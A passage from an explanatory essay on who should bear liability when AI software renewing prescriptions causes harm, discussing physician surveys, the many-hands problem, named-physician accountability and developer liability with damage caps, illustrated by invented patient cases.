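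That comparison is less favourable to clinicians than it sounds. Respondents consistently gave patients the lowest rating, which pulls down the average for individuals. If they had given the clinician 4, the patient 1 and each organisation 3, the organisations would have averaged 3 and the individuals 2.5, even though the clinician had the highest rating. The respondents also had a stake in the answer, and most came from a single university-associated hospital system.

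One respondent wrote that they would never want to use AI if clinicians bore any responsibility for its mistakes. Another wrote that "if providers are taking liability, they should be compensated". Payment is reasonable if a physician accepts a real risk, but paying physicians for the use of their name doesn't give them time to examine the cases.

A much larger survey found physicians far more willing to use such software. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* covers 2,708 physicians at 76 hospitals in 14 Chinese provinces, surveyed between May and September 2025. Of these, 78% expected to be ready within five years to adopt AI that prescribes drugs, and 55% named decisions about continuing a current treatment as a good first use. Only 1.7% could think of no suitable first use.

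The two surveys covered different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. The American respondents judged software that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. In the Chinese survey, 66% of respondents valued their own autonomy above the effectiveness of an AI system, which the researchers interpret as a preference for software whose prescriptions a doctor can change or veto. The Chinese survey also had no question about who should take the blame for errors. Three quarters of its respondents worked at top-tier hospitals, and hospital administrators chose whom to invite, so the survey may overstate enthusiasm among Chinese doctors in general.

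### Does a named physician make the system accountable?

If the medicine injures Ben, a named physician gives him someone to sue under familiar rules, so he doesn't have to persuade a court that software is a product. The physician could also lose their licence for approving a careless protocol, and perhaps for lending their name at all. A sensible doctor would therefore want to see the software's test results before agreeing to be named on thousands of prescriptions.

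But a physician whose name is on a prescription hasn't necessarily reviewed it. The threat of a lawsuit makes people more careful about things they control, and a physician who doesn't see Ben's request can't notice that he takes apixaban. If the software handles 10,000 renewals a month under one physician's name and makes one serious error in every 10,000, that physician is answerable for about 12 serious errors a year, however conscientious they are. The physician can insist on better rules, audit samples or resign, but can't prevent a particular error.

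LaRocco and colleagues call this the *many-hands problem*, in which so many people and organisations contribute to a decision that the clinician ends up accountable for actions they could not meaningfully verify. LaRocco and colleagues want liability to fall on the institutions that control how the software is designed and used.

They also propose dividing responsibility according to the source of the software's uncertainty. Responsibility belongs more naturally to the clinician if several drugs were defensible and the clinician chose one, and to the developer if the software had seen too few patients of that kind and failed to detect its limits. This works well for escalated cases, but in Ben's case the software's confidence may have been high because it had no information about the apixaban. Responsibility would then depend on whether its questions to him were adequate and whether it had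 searched the available records.

### The case for making the developer pay

The developer chooses the questions, the rules, the language model and the point at which the software escalates. It can also see errors across all its patients. A physician who learns from Ben's bleed may protect their own patients, but the developer can correct the fault for every later user by adding the missing rule.

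A cap on claims could let a developer make money from a service that does more harm than good. In the invented example used earlier for Carla, one extra serious error per 1,000 renewals meant an expected harm of $30 per renewal, while Doctronic charges $4. A developer that had to pay for all of that harm would have to make fewer errors, raise its price or stop renewing the drug. With a $200 cap on each claim, the same errors would cost it 20 cents per renewal.

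One objection to full liability is that it could drive out services that help people who would otherwise go without their medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A developer pays for the bleeds it causes but collects nothing for the strokes it prevents by keeping someone supplied with apixaban, so it may refuse patients it would be better to serve. This is a reason to compare the service's error rate with that of ordinary care, but not to let the developer cap damages at $200.

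Liability also works only if patients discover the error and make a claim. Ben might assume that the apixaban caused his bleed and never mention the app. If only one in ten injured patients claimed, the developer in the example would pay $3 per renewal for $30 of harm, which its $4 fee would still cover. So even if the developer were fully liable, someone would still need to look for unreported injuries.
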